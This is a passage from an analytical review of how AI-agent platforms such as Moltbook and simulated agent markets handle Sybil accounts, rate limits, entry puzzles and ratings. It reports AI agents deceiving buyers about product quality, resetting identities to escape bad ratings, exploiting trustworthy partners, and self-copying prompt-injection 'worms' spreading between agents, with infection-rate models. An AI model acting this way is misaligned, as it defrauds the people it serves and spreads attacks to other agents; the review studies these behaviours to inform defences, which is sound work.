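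An attacker might be able to exploit both effects by claiming to run on the same model as the target, or on a model with a good reputation. This would work if agents respond to false labels much as they do to true ones. Moltbook has had an account called ClaudeOpenBot, but anyone could have chosen that name for an agent running on a model other than Claude. Neither experiment included an attacker, so they don't show how much a false label would help.

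### Partners that nobody can recognise

Removing a model label still leaves agents with individual names. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which agents couldn't recognise one another at all. Five agents, all running on the same model, played a cooperation game like Friedman and Resnick's. Each pair played ten rounds, and then the whole cycle repeated. An agent could see what its partner had done in the current match and how often agents in general had cheated before, but not who its partner was.

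In some groups, the researchers told two of the five agents to keep cooperating even if others cheated. With reasoning models, the other three agents then cooperated more than agents in groups without these instructions. The overall effect was negative with instruction-tuned models, which answer without a long written chain of reasoning.

Cooperation can survive among strangers, at least if some of them cooperate consistently. Players who spend ten rounds with the same partner also have time to punish a cheat, unlike those who meet only once on a forum. The main experiment has no comparison groups with recognisable partners, so it can't show how much anonymity reduced cooperation.

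In a second test, agents played a single round, and the prompt told them either that their choice was anonymous or that future opponents would see it. Telling agents that future opponents would see their choice raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points in reasoning models and 3.9 points in instruction-tuned ones. When the choice was anonymous, reasoning models sometimes cheated partners with a perfect reputation more often than partners with a slightly lower one. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models were exploiting the most trustworthy partners.

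These were all small open models playing a one-round game, and only a sentence in the prompt told them that their choice was public. The result may reflect how models respond to being told that they are on record more than how they learn from consequences. Something similar may have happened in South Korea, where the law reminded people that the authorities could find them.

### Signs of common control on Moltbook

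Outsiders can't see who runs the accounts on Moltbook, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour. Zhang and colleagues looked for four signals among 27,270 agents from the first nine days:

- identical posts or comments under different names;
- pairs of agents active at the same times;
- names that differ only in a number at the end;
- agents that comment on their own posts.

Researchers found at least one signal of coordination in 3,734 agents, or 13.7%, and concluded that each of these agents belongs to a coordinated campaign. In what they call the largest single operation, 136 names posted the same text 2,411 times.

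The fourth signal, commenting on one's own posts, doesn't belong in this list. An author who answers questions under a post is doing what most Moltbook authors fail to do, and this isn't evidence of who runs any other account. The researchers found 1,183 agents that commented on their own posts. If none of them showed another signal, removing this one would lower the total to 2,551, or 9.4%.

Identical text also doesn't prove that accounts share an operator. The text posted 2,411 times was a command for creating units of a token called CLAW. Anyone who wants the token has to post a command in the same format, so the 136 names that posted it could belong to 136 separate owners, though one operator may well have run many of them. The same problem arises when agents share a model, a skill file or a comment template.

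For timing, the researchers divided the day into ten-minute windows and calculated

J = windows in which both agents were active / windows in which at least one was active

They flagged 160 pairs with J above 0.5. The highest value was 0.953, for two agents that were both active in 61 of 64 windows. That is suspicious, but two unrelated agents that post almost constantly will also overlap in most windows. The figure would be more informative if compared with the overlap expected by chance between agents equally active at the same time of day.

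Numbered names are the most persuasive signal that one operator runs several accounts. One series, coalition_node_, had 141 variants, which unrelated people are unlikely to have chosen. But Sybil accounts do harm by appearing independent, and openly numbered names do little to hide a shared operator. Only 20 agents showed three or more signals at once.

The method can just as easily miss accounts. An operator who picks varied names, spreads out the posting times and has a model rephrase every message would trigger none of these signals. The security firm Wiz counted an average of about 88 registered accounts per owner. Many of those accounts never posted, so this doesn't directly contradict the 13.7%, but it suggests that common control is far more widespread than the visible signals show.

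Many early methods for finding fake accounts on human social networks assumed that fakes befriend one another and form tight clusters. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) tested this on Renren, a Chinese social network, and found that the vast majority of fake accounts had no links to other fakes, so such methods would miss most of them. The clusters that did exist had formed by accident, which the study attributes to the tools people used to create the accounts. Agents that run on the same software could easily produce similar accidental patterns.

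Agents can also coordinate without anyone directing them. Del Giudice and colleagues cite an incident investigated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which about 700 of 1,200 separately launched agents organised themselves on a shared message board and divided up tasks. A detector could correctly have flagged these agents as coordinated, but that would not have meant that a person was giving each of them orders.

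### Known to the platform, hidden from other agents

The label experiments' apparent support for anonymity is compatible with the case against easily replaced names, because the two concern different information. Del Giudice and colleagues hid the model family, which many agents share. Each agent still had its own name, which others could vote for or write to, and a record of who had sent each message. Tian and colleagues likewise distinguished "agent1" from "agent2". Neither experiment made agents untraceable or let them change names partway through.

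A platform can therefore give each account a lasting pseudonym, hide the model's name from other agents, and store the operator's identity where only the platform can use it. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend much the same for teams of agents, where the coordinating software would keep the model's identity for debugging and accountability. The Huffington Post used a similar arrangement for human commenters in its middle phase, when its comments scored highest.

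It is less clear whether agents should see that several accounts share an operator. This information would help them discount ten comments from one source, but the shared label might also encourage those ten accounts to band together. For votes, the platform can avoid the question by counting one vote per operator, without showing agents which accounts are linked.

The argument for lasting names on human platforms should also apply to agents, because it depends on what the operator stands to lose. But none of these studies tested it on a live agent platform. Displaying real names did little to improve people's behaviour, and there is even less reason to expect it to help with agents, because they have no family or colleagues to be embarrassed in front of.

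Even a perfect register of operators would miss hijacked accounts, because they belong to different people and so would pass any check for duplicates. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can also assemble a group by compromising other agents and making them act on its behalf. It cites work on debates in which a minority of agents under an attacker's control used confident reasoning to move the others towards the attacker's answer.

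## Rate limits, newcomer caps, filters and entry tests

A platform that can't tell who runs its accounts can still restrict what each account does. A rate limit caps how often an account may act, for example at three posts a day. With this limit, an operator needs more accounts or more time to carry out large-scale abuse. The limit also slows anything that spreads between accounts, which gives moderators more time to notice and remove it. Neither effect depends on shame, taste or memory, so rate limits look like one of the safer features to copy from human platforms.

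Writing takes time, which limits how much a person can post. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes how arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, used to rely on this limit. Its volunteer moderators stepped in only when someone submitted far more papers than one person could be expected to produce. AI tools have now put that limit in doubt. Agents never had it, and one Moltbook account published 4,999 posts in one minute.

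### Limits on human platforms

WhatsApp cut the number of chats a user could forward a message to at once from 20 to five after false rumours spread on the app during elections in Brazil and India. De Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) estimated the effect of such a limit in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* They joined thousands of public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, recorded their members, and simulated a message spreading through these networks. In the simulation, a user who shares the message forwards it to at most five, 20 or 256 groups. Every member of those groups sees it and may share it in turn.

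A limit of five slowed the message by a factor of about ten, and by up to a hundred compared with a limit of 256. A highly shareable message still reached nearly everyone, partly because the basic model assumes that nobody ever loses interest. But even when the message had a lifetime of only 100 rounds, it reached more than half of the users with the limit at five.

A delay is still useful if people would soon have stopped sharing the message anyway, or if someone uses the extra time to act against it. About 80% of the images in the real groups circulated for no more than two days. De Freitas Melo and colleagues also point to a period, around 50 rounds in, when enough people have seen a false message for the platform to identify it but most have not yet passed it on. WhatsApp could disable forwarding for that message at that point.

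Approval queues hold back every post until someone checks it. *Post Approvals in Online Communities* (2022) followed 233,402 Facebook groups and found that those that introduced approvals had fewer but better posts afterwards, which members commented on more and reported less. Groups tended to introduce approvals after a sudden rise in activity, so some of the drop in posts may have been a return to normal. Leaders did not spend significantly more time in the group on average, but groups with approvals tended to appoint more leaders, so checking posts still took extra people.

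The newest evidence from human users comes from arXiv and is less encouraging. ArXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which produced almost 9,000 support tickets. On October 1, 2026, it limited each submitter to two papers a calendar month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers that October.

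That is a rise of 4.4%, when growth over the previous two years had averaged about 2.8% a month, so the cap had no visible effect on the total. It may never have been likely to, because it only affects researchers who write at least three papers a month, and most don't. The cap also counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns. Five co-authors could submit ten papers a month between them.

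The cap could succeed even if the total keeps growing, so the total isn't the best measure of success. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. If the cap stopped those authors, the queue could become easier to manage. According to a summary by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), rejected papers also count towards the limit, so authors have a reason to choose their two papers carefully. ArXiv calls the cap a stopgap, and one month is too short to judge it.

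### Moltbook's six rule changes

Moltbook changed its rules several times in its first weeks, and Zerhoudi and colleagues used the changes to study how agents respond to limits. They found 41 archived copies of the site's three instruction files, compared each copy with the one before, and identified six changes made during the period their data covered. They then compared activity in the seven days before and after each change, though they had only four days of data after the last one.

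| Date (2026) | Change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | at most 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | none visible |
| February 5 | agents visit every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | median wait for a first comment 36.2 → 51.2 seconds |
| February 8 | in the first 24 hours, at most 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community | first-day actions per new agent 32.91 → 3.96 |
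| February 14 | no cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | crypto posts there 24,055 → 4,167 a day |
| February 25 | a puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following | posts 12,176 → 31,629 a day; spam-flagged share 8.3% → 15.6% |
| about March 1 | redesigned heartbeat checklist | posts 33,868 → 17,616 a day |

The comparisons have no control group, because every agent faced the same rules. They also overlap, since the week after each change includes days from the week before the next. The dates of the changes come from archived copies of the files, which may lag behind the software.

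Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that a later influx of agents hid the effect of Moltbook's comment limit. Moltbook may also have failed to enforce the limit reliably. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* counts 4.4 million comments on February 5, five days after the limit appeared. At the maximum of 100 comments each, that would take at least 44,000 accounts, but the crawl in *Agents in the Wild* found only 27,270 agents in the first nine days. The crawl probably missed some accounts, but it is unlikely to have missed enough to explain that many comments within the limit. The very busy account's median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions is also hard to reconcile with a 20-second wait. The fault that let an agent cast 50 votes at once may have let agents exceed the comment limit too.

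**The faster heartbeat** was the opposite of a rate limit. Agents that had visited about every four hours began visiting up to eight times as often. Yet first comments took longer to arrive, and the share of posts that got any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that posts multiplied faster than agents could comment on them.

The week after the change also included February 9, when 96% of all posts were commands to mint a token, meaning to claim units of it. Over the two months covered by *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, 8.2% of these transactional posts got a comment, compared with 61.3% of ordinary ones. Even if agents had kept commenting on 90.1% of ordinary posts, the overall rate would have fallen to 32% in a week when 71% of posts were minting commands.

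After the newcomer caps took effect, new agents' average first-day actions fell from 32.91 to 3.96. Almost all of the drop was in comments. Posts fell only from 3.78 to 3.57, while other actions fell from about 29 to 0.4.

A cap of 20 comments can't easily do that, because it only affects agents that would have made more than 20. If the earlier limit of 100 comments a day was working, the most unequal way to reach an average of 29 is for 29% of new agents to make 100 comments each and the others none. Cutting those 100s to 20 would still leave an average of nearly six, or about three if agents could use two daily allowances of 100 on their first day. Either the earlier limit wasn't working, or something besides the cap changed.

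The newcomers certainly changed. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 24,478 new agents in the week before and 68,629 in the week after. In the larger dataset behind *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, 73,750 agents made their first post on February 9 alone, the day of the minting surge. The accounts that minted tokens had an overlap of under 4% with those that held conversations. An account created to mint tokens posts a few commands and has no reason to comment, regardless of the cap.

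If no new agent could post more than three times, the average couldn't be 3.57. Perhaps the software didn't enforce the cap, or perhaps the researchers counted an agent as new from its first post, while Moltbook counted from registration. Many of the accounts registered in the first days had never posted, so they could have started posting after their first 24 hours, when the cap no longer applied.

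**The crypto rule.** Moltbook added a sentence to its skill file telling agents not to post cryptocurrency promotion, NFTs or financial spam in m/general, the site's largest community. Crypto posts there fell by 83%. But their share of the community only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, which means that other posts must have fallen almost as much. The published figures imply the following:

| Posts a day in m/general | Week before | Week after | Change |
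|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto | 24,055 | 4,167 | −83% |
| Everything else | about 35,300 | about 7,500 | −79% |

The rule didn't apply to non-crypto posts, which fell by 79%, so they can serve as a rough comparison group. If crypto posts had fallen by the same proportion, about 5,100 a day would have remained. The actual figure was about 18% lower, and the rule can explain at most that difference in that week. The crypto share fell to 15.1% in the week before February 25, but minting was slowing across the whole site by then. Tokens of this kind have a fixed supply, so some minting may have ended because there were none left to claim. The rule also covered only one community, and agents could keep minting in others, such as m/mbc20.

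### The entry puzzle

Moltbook's entry test is a CAPTCHA in reverse, meant to keep out people instead of programs. It is a lobster-themed arithmetic problem in garbled text, with a time limit long enough for a language model but too short for most people. According to a copy of Moltbook's skill file on the website of the software company LM Studio, the same test applies to comments, but administrators and "trusted" agents are exempt.

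A correct answer to the puzzle shows only that the sender had access to a language model. A person can write a spam post and have a script pass the puzzle to a model, and an agent whose owner set it up to spam can solve it without help. 10a Labs describes people getting past Moltbook's earlier check, the owner's confirmation on X, to run spam and prompt injection campaigns in the platform's first weeks. The puzzle may still add a small cost to each post, since the sender needs a model call, and it can stop the simplest scripts.

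The results look terrible at first, with two and a half times as many posts and nearly double the share flagged as spam. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the test worked structurally but failed to reduce spam. Their own data on verification allow a kinder reading. Multiplying the daily totals by the share of posts in each state gives:

| Posts a day | Week before | Week after |
|---|---|---|
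| Verified | about 7,300 | about 8,700 |
| Pending | about 3,500 | about 21,100 |
| Failed | about 1,300 | about 1,800 |

Nine-tenths of the extra posts were pending. If the rule worked as intended and hid pending posts from other agents, those agents saw only about 19% more posts than before. Spam-flagged posts rose from roughly 1,000 a day to 4,900, and nearly all of that increase could have been pending posts. The public dataset records both whether a post was verified and whether it was flagged as spam, so anyone can calculate the share of spam among verified posts, which is much more relevant to the puzzle than the share among all posts.

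Hiding a post also deters only accounts that want readers. A separate website tracks minting commands and credits tokens to the accounts that post them. The researchers' crawler could collect pending posts, so that website may have been able to as well. If so, minters could have ignored the puzzle and still received their tokens. This could explain why the crypto share of m/general jumped from 15.1% to 53.1% in the same week, though nobody has tested this explanation.

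The looser rules on following arrived in the same version of the file, and Zerhoudi and colleagues think they gave marginal content a wider reach. Before-and-after totals can't separate the effects of the two changes. The puzzle may also have been running before the archived file mentioned it, because posts from the week before February 25 are already labelled verified, pending or failed.

In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Before that, an academic email address had been enough. Submissions kept growing afterwards, but an endorsement at least requires another researcher's goodwill, which a spammer can't generate with a model call.

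### Did hard constraints work and soft guidance fail?

Zerhoudi and colleagues argue from the six changes that hard constraints change what agents do immediately, while agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist they carry out. This would be useful for builders to know, and the first half is plausible on general grounds, since an agent can't make a fourth post if the server refuses it.

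The paper's choice of which changes to count as hard is questionable. The successes it lists include the crypto rule and the redesigned heartbeat, whose line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while" it credits with halving the number of posts. Both are written guidance that an agent or its owner can ignore. The comment limit, newcomer caps and puzzle did need software, but the comment limit had no visible effect, the average new agent exceeded the cap on posts, and posts more than doubled after the puzzle was introduced. The six changes nearly support the opposite conclusion when they are sorted by how Moltbook could enforce them.

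The evidence for the text-based changes is just as weak, so it doesn't support the opposite conclusion either. The drop after the redesign started from an unusually high level. Posts had jumped to more than 30,000 a day after February 25, and the 17,616 a day that followed the redesign was still 45% above the level before that jump. A short surge ending by itself could have produced the same drop. The researchers also split their data at March 5, the date of the archived copy, although they date the redesign to about March 1. If the earlier date is right, the "before" period includes several days under the new checklist.

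Another reading, which fits part of their argument, is that agents act on text when it is a step in the checklist. Agents fetch heartbeat.md on every visit but may read skill.md only once, so a recommendation in skill.md, such as the one to upvote helpful posts, may not be in their context on later visits.

The redesign moved upvoting and replying into the checklist, which allowed a test of this reading. Both hardly changed in the four days of data that followed. If putting an action in the checklist were enough to make agents do it more, replies should have risen sharply within days, at least among agents that still followed the file.

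Many accounts may not have followed the checklist at all, since a minting script never reads it and an owner can replace it. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a week in which researchers ran agents on Moltbook with their own seven-step checklist, which began by telling the agents to do every step in order. The researchers scheduled a visit every 20 minutes, more often than Moltbook's own file asked for, and each agent completed about 400 sessions. When agents hit the site's request limits, the researchers had to restart sessions by hand and adjust the schedule to stay within the limits.

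That week is a small but clear example of how written instructions differ from limits enforced by software. The owner could replace Moltbook's instructions without asking anyone but had to work around its request limits. Software limits also apply to the operators of most concern for abuse, who are the least likely to keep the platform's checklist. Written guidance can still be useful for the many agents whose owners never change it, and it might prevent a good deal of thoughtless posting.

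Moltbook's public data could show, without a new experiment, whether its software enforced these limits. If it enforced the cap of three posts, no account should have more than three in the 24 hours after it registered, and an unusual number should have exactly three. If the cap was only a request, the distribution of post counts should continue past three without a sharp drop. The same check would work for the 20-second minimum gap between one account's comments. To measure how a cap affects behaviour, Moltbook would have to randomly assign different caps to new accounts on the same day and compare the accounts.

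### One cap and many accounts

Even a perfectly enforced cap applies to an account, and an operator can have many. If the cap is c posts a day and the operator has N accounts, the most they can publish is

posts a day = N × c

Under a cap of three posts per account, the 136 names that published identical text on Moltbook could publish 408 posts. An operator with 88 accounts, the average per owner that the security firm Wiz found, could publish 264.

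The 136 names hardly needed that allowance, because even a permanent cap of three posts a day would barely have affected them. They posted their text 2,411 times in data covering nine days, or about two posts per name per day if they were active throughout. The same cap would have stopped the account that published 4,999 posts in a minute. Its owner would have needed 1,667 accounts to publish that many in a day. A cap therefore works well against a single account that floods the site, but poorly against an operator who spreads posts across many accounts.

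Newcomer caps add a waiting period, but on Moltbook it lasted only one day, and a thousand new accounts can wait at the same time. A longer wait would hinder someone who needs accounts immediately, but it would also restrict honest newcomers for longer. A cap per operator would address the use of many accounts, but the platform would have to know which accounts belong to the same operator.

Without a posting cap, an operator needs only one account to spam. With a cap of three posts a day, every three extra daily posts require another account, so anything that makes accounts harder to get also makes spam harder. On a site where registration takes a single request, creating those extra accounts is still easy.

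### When a cap stops a self-copying message

Some attacks don't need many accounts because other people's agents do the work. A message that persuades an agent to repeat it can spread from reader to reader, and a simple model shows when a limit on contacts would stop it:

R = k × p

k is the total number of other agents that a carrier exposes to the message while carrying it, and p is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the message and passes it on. Their product, R, is the average number of new carriers per carrier. The message spreads if R is above 1. If R is below 1, it dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R) agents, including the first. If p is 16% and each carrier has five contacts, R is 0.8 and the message reaches about five agents in all. With ten contacts, R is 1.6, and the tenth generation alone would have about 110 carriers.

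Researchers have begun to measure p. *Mind Viruses* (2026) tests ideas that include a request to spread them. A judge model counts an agent as infected if its memory or personality file contains the idea and an instruction to pass it on. The test follows the idea through a chain of infected agents, since a message can become less effective as agents rephrase it. In one example, about 16% of agents at the third step became infected. *AgentWorm* (2026) measured much higher success rates for a self-copying attack, from 40% with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. It assumed five contacts in each cycle of interaction.

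| Chance of uptake | R with five contacts | Most contacts that keep R below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.80 | 6 |
| 40% | 2.00 | 2 |
| 84% | 4.20 | 1 |

A cap on posts does not cap k, however, because one forum post can have many readers, and k is the number of posts times the readers of each. Three posts with 50 readers each make 150 contacts, so the message spreads if at least one reader in 150 takes it up. WhatsApp's limit has the same weakness. A group can have 256 members, so five forwards can reach up to 1,280 people, which helps explain why the simulated limit delayed shareable messages without stopping them. To stop this kind of spread, a forum would have to limit how many agents see a new or unchecked post.

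Time matters as well, because an infected agent can go on spreading the message day after day. In the projections of *AgentWorm*, owners or other safeguards clear 5% of infections in each cycle, and a cleared agent can catch the message again. The share of agents infected in the long run is

1 − [ −ln(1 − γ) / ln(1 + k × p) ]

with γ as the share cleared per cycle and k now counting contacts per cycle. For Kimi-K2.5, with p = 0.40 and five contacts, this comes to about 95%. Cutting the contacts from five to one lowers it only to about 85%, even though k × p is then just 0.4. Each agent stays infected for about 20 cycles on average, which is plenty of time to find new victims at a slow rate.

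The cap makes a much bigger difference to the share of infections that must be cleared to stop the message. With five contacts per cycle, the message dies out only if more than 67% of infections are cleared each cycle, while with one contact, 29% is enough. These figures come from a model in which any agent can meet any other, so they are not a sound basis for setting an actual limit. But they help quantify how a rate limit gives correction time to work, and they suggest that a limit without correction does little more than delay the spread.

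In the simulated networks of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a small share of agents caused most of the infections. Among agents infected early enough to pass the message on, 43% infected no one, and the top 20% caused 62% of the new infections. The three worst spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 agents. A limit on reach would mainly affect agents like these, much as arXiv's cap mainly affects its most prolific authors. The study suggests screening what the most widely read agents share, which would target the worst spreaders more directly.

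*Share-Borne AI Virus* also found that the typical delay between an agent's infection and the infections it caused was ten time steps for every model tested. The delay mainly reflected how often the schedule gave agents a turn. On a forum, the heartbeat sets that schedule for agents that follow it. When Moltbook shortened the heartbeat interval from about four hours to 30 minutes, a message that needed one visit for each step of its spread could travel up to eight times as fast. Lengthening the interval again would slow such a message for every agent that still follows the heartbeat file, much as the forwarding limit slowed messages in the WhatsApp simulations.

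## Ratings in markets run by agents

Unlike rate limits, which restrict all accounts, ratings are meant to penalize only dishonest sellers, because buyers can see how a seller treated earlier customers and go elsewhere. Ratings matter most where the seller knows a product's quality and the buyer finds out only after paying. Without some way to judge sellers, buyers offer less for everything, and sellers of good products may leave the market.

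Ratings deter a seller from cheating if

extra profit from cheating now < later profit lost because of the bad rating

Even a perfectly accurate score can fail to deter cheating. A seller who is about to leave the market has no future profit to lose, and a delay before a bad rating appears gives a seller time to cheat again. If buyers give scores little weight, a bad one costs the seller little no matter when it appears.

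### What ratings do among people

In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) tested whether buyers pay more to sellers with a good record. An experienced dealer prepared matched pairs of vintage postcard lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established name and the other under a new name with no record. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for lots sold under the established name.

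In a second experiment, buyers paid new sellers with one or two negative ratings about the same as new sellers with none. The buyers may already have distrusted all newcomers, or may not have looked beyond the total score.

The dealer behaved well under every name, so these experiments measure the reward for a good record, not how much cheating such records prevent. Resnick and colleagues describe a laboratory game that comes closer to measuring prevention. Buyers decided whether to send money, and sellers then decided whether to ship. Showing players each other's past choices made buyers more trusting and sellers more trustworthy, though repeated play with the same partner had a larger effect.

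On eBay, sellers' conduct got worse as they had less to lose. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) followed sellers' histories and found that a first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 5% into a decline of 8%. Later negative ratings hurt sales less but arrived 25% faster, perhaps because sellers had less reason to protect a record that was already damaged. Just before leaving the site, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some were probably cheating buyers, while others may have lost interest and shipped late.

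Ratings can also be too positive. When Resnick and colleagues ran their experiment, eBay buyers and sellers rated each other, so a buyer might praise a seller in the hope of being praised in return, or withhold a complaint for fear of receiving one. Sellers received negative ratings only 1% of the time. In the two agent markets with public scores described below, only buyers give ratings, so neither market tests whether agents would retaliate.

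### A market with hidden quality

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated shop called TruthMarketTwin, where ten seller agents and ten buyer agents trade for ten rounds. Sellers choose a product's real quality and its advertised quality separately. The platform sets the price at $8 for products advertised as high quality and $3 for those advertised as low quality. A high-quality product costs $4 to make and is worth $12 to the buyer, while a low-quality one costs $2 and is worth $4.

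| Real quality | Advertised as | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $4 | $4 |
| Low | Low | $1 | $1 |
| Low | High | $6 | −$4 |
| High | Low | −$1 | $9 |

Each round has four phases:

1. If the researchers have switched on messaging, sellers write to other sellers and buyers to other buyers.
2. Each seller lists products, with $18 to spend on making them.
3. Buyers take turns in random order. They see the advertised quality, the price and the seller's totals of thumbs up and thumbs down, but not the real quality.
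4. Buyers learn what they received and rate each purchase.

The ratings become public only after a delay. With a two-round delay, for example, buyers would see a rating from round 3 in round 5 and would never see ratings from rounds 9 and 10.

Given these numbers, it is hard for ratings to deter a determined cheat. An honest seller can make four high-quality products a round and earn $16. A cheat can make nine low-quality ones, sell them as high quality and earn $54, if buyers have enough money. The extra $38 is more than two rounds of honest profit. Even if every buyer shunned the seller from the next round on, cheating would still pay in rounds 8, 9 and 10. If buyers took one round longer to react, it would also pay in round 7. From a certain round onwards, sellers in TruthMarketTwin can also wipe their record by re-entering the market, which further weakens the threat of losing buyers.

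### How sellers behaved under ratings alone

All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that is far behind current ones. The main comparison used five runs for each set of rules. When ratings were the only check on sellers, buyers made an average of 357 purchases per run, of which 45.8 (13%) were low-quality products sold as high quality. Fakes made up 17% of products advertised as high quality. In another set of ratings-only runs, where the researchers also interviewed the sellers, fakes made up 26.2% of everything listed. Lei and colleagues do not explain the difference.

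The sellers' instructions allowed them to advertise any quality and made profit their sole objective, but did not tell them to cheat. Sellers made an average profit of about $12 per round, less than the $16 they could have made by selling only high-quality products, honestly advertised. The paper's description of their behaviour as rational exploitation is therefore hard to accept.

In interviews, 100% of sellers said they would exploit the end of the market, but the question was hypothetical. The researchers asked each seller to imagine that the market would close after the current round and its reputation would disappear, and then asked whether it would switch to low quality "to maximize profit" or remain honest. Switching is the obvious answer for an agent whose prompt tells it to maximise profit, and that answer doesn't show what the agent would do in a real final round.

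Other questions had similar problems. Every seller was told that it had collected many bad reviews through fraud, whether or not it had, and was asked if it would start again under a clean identity. Sellers said yes in 63.4% of cases. They were also asked whether they would cut their prices to build a reputation, although sellers in this market can't set prices.

The evidence from actual behaviour is weaker. Sellers did reset their identities about 11 times per run. In rounds 8 to 10, their written reasoning about fake products turned more openly to deception. This fits the pattern among eBay sellers, whose negative feedback rose before they left (by 44%, according to Lei and colleagues). However, sellers made the most low-quality products in the first round, about 48 of the roughly 141 per run. Some of those were honestly labelled, and the paper doesn't count fakes by round, so it isn't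 clear that cheating rose towards the end.

A bigger problem is that bad ratings did not reduce sales. Buyers had $60 each per round, far more than they needed, and bought every product on offer, whatever the seller's rating. Lei and colleagues designed the market this way so that shortages of demand would not affect sellers' choices, and they acknowledge that a seller seeking only profit would cheat every time under these conditions.

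So these runs can't show that agents found a way around the threat of lost sales, because there was no such threat. They do show that GPT-4o sellers cheated much less than their incentives allowed. Ratings may have contributed, since the prompt told sellers that a higher rating might attract more buyers. The model's trained honesty may have contributed too. A market without ratings would help separate the two, but the study had none. (A version that added deposits had fewer fakes, and the next section covers it.)

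The buyers had little reason to stop buying altogether, though they would have done better to avoid the worst sellers. A buyer gains $4 from a product advertised as high quality if it is genuine and loses $4 if it is fake, so buying is worthwhile on average as long as fewer than half are fakes. With 17% fakes, the average gain was about $2.60.

Sellers cheated even less in runs where they could message one another and the researchers had posted news of financial trouble, such as higher platform fees, a price war or a loan payment falling due. Fakes fell to 7 to 10 per run, about 2% of sales. One would expect sellers short of money to cheat more. Messaging may have spread honest plans, or the news may have made sellers more careful, but no reported run had messaging without bad news.

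### A newer model in a different market

No direct repeat of TruthMarketTwin with a newer model has turned up. The closest study, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), used GPT-5.1. It concerns expert services, like car repair, where the seller knows what the customer needs but the customer doesn't. Four experts and four customers traded for 16 rounds. An expert could cheat by giving a cheap treatment that didn't fix a big problem, giving an expensive one the customer didn't need, or charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one.

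In half of the markets, the experts kept the same labels throughout, so customers could recognise one that had cheated them. In the other half, the labels changed every round. Customers saw only their own history, so the comparison tests the effect of private memory of an expert, not of a public score.

The effects were small and inconsistent. When the prompt gave experts no particular objective, those whom customers could recognise planned to leave a big problem unsolved about six percentage points less often, but they still planned to do so in most cases. Customers earned more in total ($184 instead of $103). When the prompt told experts to maximise their own payoff, recognition hardly changed their honesty, and customers earned $55 instead of $160, which was less than the $102 they could have had by staying out of the market. Experts told to care only about fairness sold unnecessary treatments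 more often when customers could recognise them.

Erlei and Meub attribute much of this to the customers, which kept returning to experts that had lost them money as long as prices were low enough. Reputation also had a less stable effect than in an earlier experiment with people in the same kind of market. GPT-5.1 is much more capable than GPT-4o, so a lack of ability probably doesn't fully explain why agent buyers fail to punish cheats.

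### One deceiver and twelve used-car sellers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) includes a market in which sellers could lose business because of bad ratings. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One deceiver controlled 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the sellers and used them to advertise poor cars as better ones, varying the writing style so that the listings didn't look alike.

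In each round, a buyer saw up to five random listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's score, and could buy one car or none. It could also see its own last ten purchases. Sellers' names were hidden, so the score was the main evidence of a seller's past. After a purchase, the buyer voted on how well the description had matched the car. The score was the share of upvotes among the last ten votes. When a fraudulent seller's score dropped below 0.3, the deceiver replaced that seller with a new name whose score started at 0.8.

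Honest sellers' scores stayed close to 1, while fraudulent sellers' scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. The fraudulent sellers' scores probably understate how harshly buyers rated them, because the deceiver kept replacing the lowest-scoring names with new ones that started at 0.8.

Karten and colleagues report that buyers did not use this gap systematically. With three fraudulent sellers, the deceiver took less than 5% of revenue, and with nine it took 10–17%, depending on which model the buyers ran on. These are results from separate markets, so they don't describe a deceiver gaining ground over time. They also look different beside the share of sellers that were fraudulent:

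| Fraudulent sellers | Share of sellers | Share of revenue | Revenue of a fraudulent seller relative to an honest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 12 | 25% | under 5% | under 16% |
| 9 of 12 | 75% | 10–17% | about 4–7% |

The last column divides each group's revenue by its number of sellers. If buyers had chosen at random among similarly priced cars, the figure would be close to 100%. Buyers clearly avoided most of the fraud, and did so at least as well when it was common. They also passed more often in the market with nine fraudulent sellers, making about six bids a round instead of ten, so part of the damage was a drop in trade overall, as happens when buyers distrust every seller.

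It is less clear that the scores caused this result. Buyers could also notice an odd price or a vague description, or remember a bad purchase. The design included markets with hidden scores, which would have settled the question, but the paper reports no results from them.

Buyers did better with a more sceptical prompt. It gave them the usual price range for each level of quality, warned them that some sellers lie, and told them to weigh the description, the score and their own past purchases, and to reflect on earlier decisions. When buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash and six sellers were fraudulent, this prompt cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30%, for instance from 10% to 7%, with little loss of trade. Buyers had been losing heavily on their purchases and now nearly broke even.

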